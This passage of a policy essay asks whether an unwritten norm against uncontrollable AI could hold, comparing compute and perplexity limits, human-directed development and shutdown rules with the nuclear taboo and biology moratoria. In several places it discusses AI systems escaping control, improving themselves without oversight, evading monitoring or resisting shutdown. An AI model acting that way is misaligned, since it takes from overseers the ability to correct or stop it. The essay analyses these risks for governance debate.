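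Better algorithms also leave less for inspectors to detect, because they reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. That amount has been falling about threefold a year, according to Scher and colleagues. If that continued for a little over four years, a result that once took 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take 10<sup>22</sup>. The draft lets anyone carry out a run of that size without permission, and 16 H100s could finish it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

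The research ban is supposed to stop this decline, but it is the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach. So chip monitoring, though relatively easy, will keep working only if governments can also prevent discoveries they are unlikely to see. The draft lets its technical body tighten the limits, but that would bring more small clusters under inspection, which are hard to find. Barnett and Scher make a similar point about sabotage. Rivals can now watch each other's projects because frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but it may come to need fewer.

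Delay would also give inspectors more to monitor. Scher and colleagues focused on training because it seemed that running the models of August 2025 could not speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warn that once models can do a large part of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor what existing models are working on, which is far more intrusive. Models have since become much better at AI research, so a treaty signed today would probably need some of this monitoring from the start.

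### Whether writing a norm down strengthens it

Schelling put less weight on written agreements. He observes that when the United States took the position at a 1954 NATO meeting that nuclear weapons had become conventional, declaring this could not make it true. He argues that tacit conventions are "sometimes harder to destroy than explicit ones" because they exist in people's minds, where no official can repeal them.

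Events since then partly support him. The 1987 missile treaty was meant to last indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The halt to nuclear testing outlasted both the US Senate's rejection of the test ban treaty in 1999 and Russia's withdrawal of its ratification. A government that is unhappy with a treaty can formally reject it, and the treaty usually includes a clause explaining how to leave.

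But Schelling was describing a convention that already existed and that nobody could break in secret. An AI norm has neither advantage yet. In the same lecture, Schelling also urged the Senate to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty, mainly because he thought the symbolic effect of nearly 200 ratifications would strengthen the unwritten norm by adding to the revulsion against using nuclear weapons.

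Informal restraint can also prepare the way for a treaty. Nixon gave up biological weapons three years before the convention banned them, and most of the nuclear powers had stopped testing before they signed the 1996 test ban treaty. An informal pause in testing that began in 1958 also came before the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests, but it collapsed in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing, which shows that informal restraint can fail. The United States, Britain and Russia have kept to the written ban since 1963.

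Putting the nuclear test ban in writing helped in 1963 because the governments that mattered wanted to stop, everyone could recognise a violation, and monitors could detect one from abroad. But the treaty exempted underground tests because they were hard to detect, and the nuclear powers went on testing underground for decades. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could create a similar loophole for AI. A developer could stay just under the limit, concentrate on getting more out of each operation, and truthfully tell critics that it was obeying the treaty. Under an unwritten norm, those critics could still object that the system was dangerous, though the developer could more easily deny that it had broken any rule.

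Critical states are more likely to refuse a written treaty when it asks for much more than they already accept, as the Baruch Plan did. Scher and colleagues know this, and the path they sketch starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders. Hotlines, notice of large training runs and exchanges of data centre locations would come next, followed by binding limits. They also hope to push dangerous research "outside of accepted social norms", and they expect whistleblowers to come forward because concern about AI would have to be widespread before a treaty was possible. Their treaty therefore depends on much of the same belief that would make up an unwritten norm.

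If the United States and China had to vote on the full draft now, they would probably reject it, and a public rejection could do more damage than having no treaty. Both would be on record as wanting to keep the option of building superintelligence. They would give up much less by declaring their biggest data centres, and satellites could already check many of the declarations.

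## Can states recognise the forbidden act?

An unwritten norm has no inspectors and no agreed text, so people must be able to tell for themselves when somebody has broken it. Most limits that have lasted without a treaty ban a whole kind of act, not just a large amount of it, so even a small violation is easy to notice. It is hard to find a limit like that for uncontrollable AI.

### Limits that ignore size

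By the end of Eisenhower's presidency, some nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Schelling asks why a military could not treat these as ordinary weapons, for example by using a nuclear depth charge against a submarine far out at sea. He had heard two answers. Some people felt that everything nuclear was simply different, and that anyone who had to ask why would not understand the answer. Others argued that once a military had used a small nuclear weapon, there would be no natural stopping point before the large ones. They sometimes compared that first use to a recovering alcoholic having "one little drink".

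The neutron bomb is a small nuclear weapon that kills mostly with radiation and does little damage to buildings. When the Carter administration considered producing it, opponents objected to the same features that its supporters advertised. They argued that commanders might be tempted to use such a mild weapon where they would never have used another nuclear one, which would blur the "firebreak" between nuclear and conventional war. Carter put off production, but Reagan later went ahead with it. No army has used the bomb, so the limit on use survived even though opponents failed to stop its production.

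Engineers also wanted to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as blasting harbours in developing countries or new river beds in northern Russia. According to Schelling, the decisive argument against this was that it would get the world used to nuclear explosions and weaken the inhibition against nuclear weapons. (The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred peaceful explosions anyway.) People who want to keep a prohibition clear may therefore have to give up some useful and fairly harmless things that it covers.

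Borders and nationality can serve as bright lines, just as types of weapon can. In the Korean War, American bombers respected the Chinese border at the Yalu River. Schelling writes that even if General MacArthur had conquered all of North Korea, he could not have argued that going into China did not matter because it was only a little way. Similarly, a single company of American infantry in Israel would look like a deeper involvement in a war than $5 billion worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts, although the supplies would affect the fighting far more.

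Schelling thinks nuclear weapons are unique largely because people perceive them as unique. This is encouraging for AI campaigners, since it suggests a line can work as a focal point without matching the danger exactly. But the Yalu River was a border long before the Korean War, and everyone could already tell a nuclear explosive from a conventional one. Campaigners would have to teach people to see a line in AI development that hardly anyone notices now.

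### Breaking the norm by mistake

A government knows whether it has fired a nuclear weapon, but the head of an AI company cannot know in the same way whether a new system is uncontrollable. That depends on how the system will behave in situations nobody has tested, and competent engineers disagree about such predictions. Nobody sets out to build uncontrollable AI, so a company that builds it will probably believe, perhaps with good reasons, that it has kept the norm.

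Even if ten companies are each right to be 95% confident that they can control their own AI systems, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them cannot, assuming their errors are independent. Yet anyone who accused a particular company of building uncontrollable AI would probably be wrong, and the company could sincerely reply that the norm applied to someone else's system.

The outcome may not show whether a system was uncontrollable until it is too late to help. If a system escapes and nobody can stop it, everyone will recognise the violation, but too late for shame to prevent it. If it does not escape, the company that built it will say it was controllable all along, even if the company was only lucky. Nuclear restraint built up a record because everyone could see that no state had used the bomb again. A few years without an AI catastrophe would leave people arguing about whether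 companies had respected the norm or had broken it without consequences.

Drink-driving laws deal with a similar problem. A driver who has had four drinks may think he is safe, and he usually gets home. Legislators therefore set a blood alcohol limit, and a driver who exceeds it breaks the law even if he thinks he is safe and hits no one. An AI norm would likewise have to forbid a visible act that stands in for the danger.

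### Five possible lines

The table compares five acts that a norm might forbid. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Forbidden act | Can outsiders see it? | Is the line sharp? | How closely does it follow the danger? | How easy is evasion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with more than a set amount of computation | Partly, since large data centres are visible but the runs inside them are not | Yes as a number, but no change of kind | Loosely, and less so as methods improve | Fairly easy, with more efficient methods |
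| Building a system that scores above a set level of capability | Only if the developer tests honestly and publishes | No, because scores rise gradually | Better than computation does | Fairly easy, with weak tests |
| Letting AI carry out its own development without human direction | Rarely, without help from insiders | In principle, though human direction can fade gradually | Closely | Easy, if people approve everything they see |
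| Building a system that people cannot shut down | Usually only after something goes wrong | Yes, once somebody tries | Very closely | Easy in a test, hard in an emergency |
| Releasing a system without an accepted safety case | Yes | Yes, if people agree on who must accept it | Weakly, since a system may escape before release | Easy, by keeping the system in-house |

No line does well in every column. A release is the easiest for outsiders to see, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone can control the system. A failed shutdown is much better evidence of lost control, but it may come too late to act on.

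Training computation is an attractive basis for a norm because it is a single number that a developer knows in advance, but a fixed limit catches fewer capable models as algorithms improve. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than any model had used at the time. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than this, often much less. They included some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve and reveals three powerful internal models"). A norm against crossing 10<sup>26</sup> would not have covered these models.

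The limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would probably still cover these models, but it is a poor basis for moral outrage. Few people would be shocked that a company had used 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and no company would see itself differently for having done so. Inspectors can enforce such a limit, but an unwritten norm also has to work among people who are not inspectors.

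### The argument over perplexity

In late 2026 the leading American companies began to argue publicly about what a shared limit should measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it did not see in training. Developers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

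OpenAI measures this on a set of its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) ("OpenAI wants to measure the pace of AI by perplexity"). GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists them. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token an average probability of about 37%, the mathematical model about 47%, and a model at 0.70 would give it about 50%. (These are geometric averages.)

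The measure has an advantage over computation because it also reflects improvements in pretraining methods. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers it for that reason. But the scale is smooth, so if important abilities do appear near 0.70, people will learn exactly where only after somebody has reached that point.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, based a proposal on the measurement. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on these limits and could loosen them as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wanted the first limit to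 depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where this limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback on its results. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss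 than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit"). It might, for instance, leave some kinds of text out of pretraining and train the model on them later. The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

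Kaplan works for a competitor, and the capability scores come from Anthropic's own assessment, but independent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index still rose about half as fast as the best open models' scores did (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress and would not stop anyone from reaching a dangerous level.

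A shared limit on loss would also need a shared test. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company uses its own data and units. If a shared test were published, developers could train on the answers, but keeping it secret would require a trusted keeper, which an unwritten norm does not provide.

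Kaplan would also track measures other than loss, including a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear than loss is, but they are no more precise, and capability is particularly hard to put on a scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do. An extra ten points might be a small improvement or a very large one, so a capability limit of 150 would mean little to anyone who did not already understand the test.

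Perplexity could still be useful as a warning. If the perplexity of a company's model suddenly fell, its rivals and its own staff would know to ask questions. But people can't condemn a drop in perplexity the way they condemn a nuclear explosion.

### Lines at a human decision

The two companies come closer to agreeing on a different line. Kaplan writes that developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that improves itself or builds its successors unsupervised. Pachocki warned in September that models would soon be able to improve themselves without human intervention, and called for "extreme caution", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). That month OpenAI also reported the share of its research that AI agents now handle. It added that people still set the priorities, judge which results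 to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, according to Fortune (2026).

Companies usually say they have not crossed a line only if they think somebody would mind. OpenAI's reassurance is therefore slight evidence that such a norm may be starting, though any company would tell nervous customers the same thing. The line also has the advantage of separating processes in which a person decides to train the next system from those in which no person does.

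Human direction can fade without anyone deciding to give it up. Researchers might choose every experiment at first, then approve experiments in batches, then read a weekly summary and approve whatever the AI recommends. At each stage the company could truthfully say that people were in charge. A narrower rule would be easier to apply. It could require a named person to authorise every training run meant to produce a more capable system, and to be able to explain what has changed since the last one. Outsiders still could not see a violation, but an employee could see it and describe it to a journalist in one sentence.

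The termination principle, which forbids systems that people cannot shut down, is even easier to explain. But a system that stops during a test might not stop later, when it has a reason to continue. The principle also covers the already common practice of publishing models for anyone to download, because nobody can then switch off every copy. Supporters would have to treat every such release as a violation or explain why today's models do not count. The easiest explanation is that today's models are too weak to matter, which again raises the question of how much capability is too much.

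Requiring a safety case deals best with developers who sincerely believe their systems are controllable, because the violation is going ahead without first persuading others. A company that did so could not excuse itself by saying that its system was controllable, just as a drug company cannot excuse selling an unapproved medicine by saying that it works. To cover escapes from the laboratory, the norm would have to require a safety case before training or internal use as well as before release. Violations would then be harder to detect, since companies can hide internal systems. The norm would also need a reviewer that both American and Chinese developers accepted. No such reviewer exists, and companies that chose their own would tend to choose lenient ones.

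### How small steps wear a line down

Even a clear prohibition can weaken if people accept an exception that seems reasonable. Goddard and Larkin examine this danger in the case of precision nuclear weapons, which combine a low explosive yield with accurate guidance. How these weapons would affect the nuclear taboo depends on why people object to nuclear weapons.

If people reject nuclear weapons on principle, a smaller, more accurate one is just as unacceptable. If they object because nuclear weapons kill civilians indiscriminately, the objection may not apply to a weapon that kills few civilians. Fear of retaliation could weaken because small weapons would do less damage, or grow because an enemy would be readier to use them.

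Surveys suggest that much of the public objects to nuclear strikes mainly because they kill civilians. Dill, Sagan and Valentino, whose work Goddard and Larkin discuss, found that people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel preferred conventional weapons, other things being equal. They became more willing to support a nuclear strike when it would work better, and less willing as civilian deaths rose. Other experiments found lower support when participants learned about the disadvantages of nuclear use, so these attitudes are not fixed. Still, a government with a precise nuclear weapon could appeal to the strong norm of protecting civilians to justify breaking the nuclear taboo. Goddard and Larkin warn that strong norms can have unintended effects of this kind.

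Like the objection about civilians, the norm against uncontrollable AI is based on a concern that a better product might address. A developer can say, perhaps correctly, that its new system is easier to monitor than the last one, and can point out that it is only slightly more capable. Anyone who accepted the last system then has to explain why a further 2% increase in capability is intolerable. After twenty such increases, the system would be almost 50% more capable, and nobody would have had an obvious moment to object.

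OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits has this weakness by design. Changing the limits makes sense as regulation, since a fixed limit would forbid systems that people had learned to control. But each time companies raise a limit, they make the next increase easier, especially if they judge their own safeguards. If the limits have to change, there needs to be a fixed rule about who may change them.

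Governments and companies can also weaken a line deliberately. In 1954 American officials discussed using atomic bombs to save the besieged French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. Schelling cites McGeorge Bundy's suggestion that Dulles and Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to use the bombs partly to make them internationally acceptable. An AI company could similarly let AI develop a harmless speech-recognition program without supervision, and later cite the project as a precedent. Campaigners defending the line would have to object even to the harmless project, as opponents of peaceful nuclear explosions did, and they would probably look unreasonable.

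### Human control of nuclear launch

Governments have already set one limit on AI that most people can understand: humans, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The idea is older than modern AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for ordering a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Its designers considered making it fully automatic but reportedly left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

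The United States stated the modern version in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. That year the United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in a paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference. The American and Chinese presidents, Biden and Xi, made their declaration when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Russia joined neither the three-country commitment nor the 2024 declaration.

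A rule against letting computers launch nuclear weapons was easier to state than a norm against uncontrollable AI because it concerns one decision that nuclear states already know how to identify. Nobody has to predict how a future system will behave or agree on what superintelligence is. These governments were also already following the rule, which protects the power of the leaders who endorse it, and no company makes money by breaking it.

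It is less clear that the line will stay meaningful. No foreign inspector can look inside a nuclear command system, where AI could gradually take over interpreting warnings and suggesting responses. A president with a few minutes to decide might have little choice but to follow its advice. The 2022 American promise covers the actions that inform the decision, but the Lima statement mentions only the decision itself.

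An equivalent norm for AI development would require humans, not AI, to decide whether to build the next system. It would be almost as easy to state, but keeping it would mean giving up much more. A nuclear power loses very little by leaving launch decisions to people, whereas an AI company that waits for people to understand and approve each step works more slowly than a rival that does not.

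## Does a norm need a disaster first? The record of research moratoria

Several nuclear powers promised to keep launch decisions in human hands before any computer had started a war, but more demanding restraint has often come only after a catastrophe. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) states as a general rule that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The League of Nations came out of the First World War and the United Nations out of the Second. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima, and the taboo on chemical weapons owes much to the gas attacks at Ypres and Passchendaele.

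A crisis is not always necessary or sufficient for governments to act. Chesterman mentions one case of swift action, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They acted before many people had come to harm, although scientists had already reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments still find it hard to act on climate change, even though scientists broadly agree about the problem and the damage is visible.

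Chesterman is also writing about institutions, which need money and staff. A norm needs only a shared belief, so it might form after a smaller shock or none at all. Biologists have several times held back from research that had not yet hurt anyone, so their record is a better test of whether an unwritten norm needs a disaster first.

### Recombinant DNA: a pause of seven months

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA and join pieces from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 a younger colleague, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object. Pollack feared that such a hybrid could end up in *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg postponed that part of the work. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima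 condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991).

By 1973 a new enzyme had made the technique much easier, and biologists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at MIT in April 1974. In July the group published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. The group asked researchers only to "carefully weigh" experiments with other animal DNA, which left much of the field free to continue.

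Any laboratory with the enzyme could have ignored them, and the letter carried no penalties. Even so, *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that the moratorium was "universally observed". Berg and Singer helped to organise the response to the hazard, so they are not neutral judges, but open defiance would have been hard to miss. Fredrickson explains that scientists earn credit for a discovery by publishing it in enough detail for others to check. A biologist who broke the moratorium would therefore have gained no credit until he published the experiment, which would have revealed the breach. Some researchers also made their restraint public. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum in which he pledged to stop his own experiments of the first kind.

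The claim that all scientists observed the pause is believable for open science but means little outside it, because weapons scientists do not need to publish. Soviet delegates attended the conference that ended the pause, and one told the audience that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Yet scientists in the secret Soviet biological weapons programme later made antibiotic-resistant germs.

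The conference, held in February 1975 at Asilomar on the California coast, brought together about 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists. James Watson, who had signed the letter asking for the pause, now wanted to end it without the strict rules that one working group proposed. On the last morning, a large majority backed a statement by the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Only four or five people voted against the final document. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted it as interim rules.

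Full guidelines followed in July 1976. They matched each type of experiment to a level of protection, and some experiments required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed controls in the 1970s, but none became law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. NIH funded most of the research and could withhold that funding. It relaxed the rules substantially from the end of 1978. Berg and Singer report that scientists had done millions of experiments by 1995 with no documented hazard to public health.

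Biologists held back in 1974 without knowing that the danger would turn out to be imaginary, though a sceptic can object that they gave up only a few experiments, and only briefly. They had also had a scare to learn from. Makers had grown early polio vaccine in monkey cells, and some batches given to the public contained live SV40. Experts found no sign that the recipients developed more cancer, so this was a near miss at most.

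### Bird flu and its relatives: from a pause to a ban

Gain-of-function research makes a germ more transmissible or more harmful, often to learn how it might evolve in nature. In 2012 two teams reported that they had modified H5N1 bird flu to spread between ferrets through the air. The outcry led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

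In October 2014, the American government imposed its own pause, stopping new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or easier for them to catch through the air. The announcement (U.S. Government, 2014) cited recent safety incidents. That summer, workers at a federal laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and scientists had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Nobody fell ill, so officials were again reacting to near misses.

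The pause stopped one class of grants, and the head of a funding agency could exempt urgent projects. Officials encouraged privately funded scientists to join but did not require it. Foreign laboratories could also continue, and Popular Science's *U.S. To Stop Funding Superviruses, For Now* notes that a Dutch team had done one of the best-known bird flu experiments. The article says the funding was also foreign, but NIH had helped pay for the experiment, so an American funder had more influence abroad than the article suggests. NIH could easily check whether its own grantees complied, because it approved every grant, but the public could see less. NIH's director, Francis Collins, said afterwards that the agency had kept funding some gain-of-function experiments during the pause, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

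The pause lasted more than three years, though officials had expected it to last less than one. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) records that it ended in December 2017, when the health department issued a framework for reviewing risky proposals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the 2012 studies, said his team would now propose experiments it could not do during the pause. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* also quotes two critics. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, would have preferred to see the framework working before the pause ended. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch worried about the rule that applicants must show there is no safer way to answer their question. Anyone asking whether a particular strain can evolve to spread easily would pass, he argued, because only a dangerous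 experiment can answer that question.

In July 2026 the government replaced this system with something closer to a ban. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research that would make germs more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. Researchers who unexpectedly get such a result must stop and report it within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Each year reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the projects that their leaders have declared free of such risk. The government also suggests that journal editors look harder at risky papers. But the policy does not ban privately funded work, and such a ban would take a new law.

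By then, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) ("New American rules on high-risk pathogen research divide scientists"), the COVID-19 pandemic had increased fears of laboratory accidents, although people still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. The United States paused this research after near misses and banned federal funding for it after a catastrophe, which partly supports Chesterman's rule.

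The ban's scope is also unclear. Forty projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told the same publication that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad definitions will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

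### Edited babies: a norm that survived a breach

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo in a way that later generations can inherit. Scientists opposed it long before they had a good tool for it. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that many scientists thought it "should not even be considered" without indisputable medical value and complete assurance of safety. After the editing tool CRISPR made it practical, UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a halt, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing* (2015). In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society.

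Most families gave up little by waiting for embryo editing, because parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened. But CRISPR is cheap, and a fertility clinic with skilled staff could break the norm without outsiders noticing, since an edited baby looks like any other.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese investigators said he had raised his own funds and deliberately avoided oversight. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and none had warned the public. He Jiankui was also reportedly encouraged by a 2017 report by the American national academies, which said clinical trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions.

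Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made such work a specific crime. In 2019 Berg and other prominent scientists called for a global moratorium on heritable editing in the clinic. The same year the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature and he did not go ahead.

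Schelling thought nobody could know whether the nuclear tradition would recover from a breach. The norm against creating gene-edited babies did recover from one, and became stricter. It helped that the breach involved only three children, the third born in 2019, and that the norm's defenders had time to respond. It also helped that He Jiankui wanted recognition, because if he had kept quiet, nobody might have found out. Some people still contest the norm, and in 2025 several American start-ups announced research towards editing embryos safely.

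### Mirror life: restraint before anyone can build it

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left- and right-handed. Natural DNA is right-handed and natural proteins are left-handed. Chemists can already make the opposite versions, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of them. Immune systems, predators and most medicines work on molecules of the natural handedness, so such a bacterium might evade all of them, spread through the environment and do irreversible harm, according to RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026).

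In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror life and called for a moratorium on creating it, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* ("Warning on mirror biology"). The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of them had been working towards creating it themselves but had stopped, and that nobody is thought to be pursuing it now.

They gave up a scientific ambition, but hardly any money depended on it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found two American grants for the purpose, awarded in 2019 and worth nearly $4 million together. Useful research can mostly continue. Mirror molecules may make good medicines because they last longer in the body, and a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, quoted by UNU, calls their risks low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". A group of experts convened by the UK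 Government (2025) recommended a clear line between making individual molecules and making anything that can replicate itself, and a biologist can see which side of that line an experiment falls on.

It is too early to know whether the restraint will last, because nobody can yet build mirror life. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists could develop it in perhaps ten to thirty years. But the UN's advisers said in March 2026 that the ability to build it was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. Once the work becomes easier, a government, a terrorist or a curious researcher could break the restraint.

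So far the norm against creating mirror life is stronger among scientists than in law. Participants at a 2025 conference held in the spirit of Asilomar signed an appeal against creating it unless research convincingly shows that it poses no severe risk, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 added a ban on federal funding. But no government had passed a law against the research by September 2026, and Huxiu reports that scientists disagree about whether a ban is right yet. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) hopes that voluntary commitments by scientists and funders will prepare the way for governments to act. In the RAND strategy, Kalra and colleagues urge officials to start on legislation and treaties now, because both take years.

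The norm against building mirror life is the best evidence that a norm can form without a disaster. There have been no accidents or injuries involving mirror organisms, and the people best placed to build one were among the first to object. This kind of norm is also the easiest to start, because almost nobody has to stop what they are doing.

### Blinding lasers: a weapon banned before wide use

Governments also acted early against lasers that blind soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland raised the problem in 1986, and the Red Cross gathered doctors and military experts to study it. By 1995 a Chinese company was offering a laser for sale that could damage eyes at long range, and the American military was developing similar devices. The United States had resisted a ban but changed its policy that September. In October governments adopted a protocol against using or transferring lasers specifically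 designed to blind people permanently.

Armies gave up blinding lasers, which few of them had, and kept the lasers they used to measure distance and guide bombs. Any advanced military could have broken the ban, but eye surgeons would have noticed many soldiers with the same burns. Since the protocol banning them took effect in 1998, no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale, although pilots have complained of lasers aimed at their aircraft.

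This was a written treaty, so it is only indirect evidence about unwritten norms, but it does show that people can be horrified by a harm they have only imagined. Blindness is familiar, though, and generals could picture it happening to their own troops. Few people can picture losing control of an AI system in the same way.

The protocol's wording would not work for AI because it depends on what a laser is designed to do. A similar rule would excuse every builder who lost control of an AI by accident.

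### What frontier AI has in common with these cases

Restraint lasted longest, or looks most promising, where the experts were few and knew one another, researchers lost little by waiting, funders and journals could enforce a rule, and people in the laboratory could recognise a violation.

| Case | Small expert community | Low cost of waiting | Control by funders and journals | Line visible in the laboratory |
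|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Yes, for a few months | Strong | Yes |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Fairly small | For most biologists | Strong in the United States only | Partly, since it depends on expected results |
| Heritable genome editing, 2018 | No | Yes, for most families | Weak, since a clinic can pay for itself | Yes |
| Mirror life, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Fairly strong | Yes |
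| Blinding lasers, 1995 | A few militaries | Yes | Governments were the buyers | Yes, by purpose |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | A few companies with thousands of staff | No | Weak | Hardly |

Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the condition of a small community. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have 5,000 technical staff, more than thirty times the number of scientists at Asilomar, but far fewer people make the decisions. Chesterman writes that "a handful of men" control the computing, cloud services and model development that matter most, which is fewer people than voted at Asilomar.

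AI researchers would find it much harder to agree on a pause. Berg's colleagues put off a few experiments for seven months, when no company yet depended on recombinant DNA. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique during the pause, and the first big biotechnology firm, Genentech, opened in 1976. Berg doubted in 2008 that anyone could repeat such a consensus, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*. He pointed out that most biologists in the 1970s worked for public institutions and could speak freely, but by 2008 many worked for companies. AI is a more extreme case, since companies and their investors pay for nearly all frontier development and expect to profit from being first.

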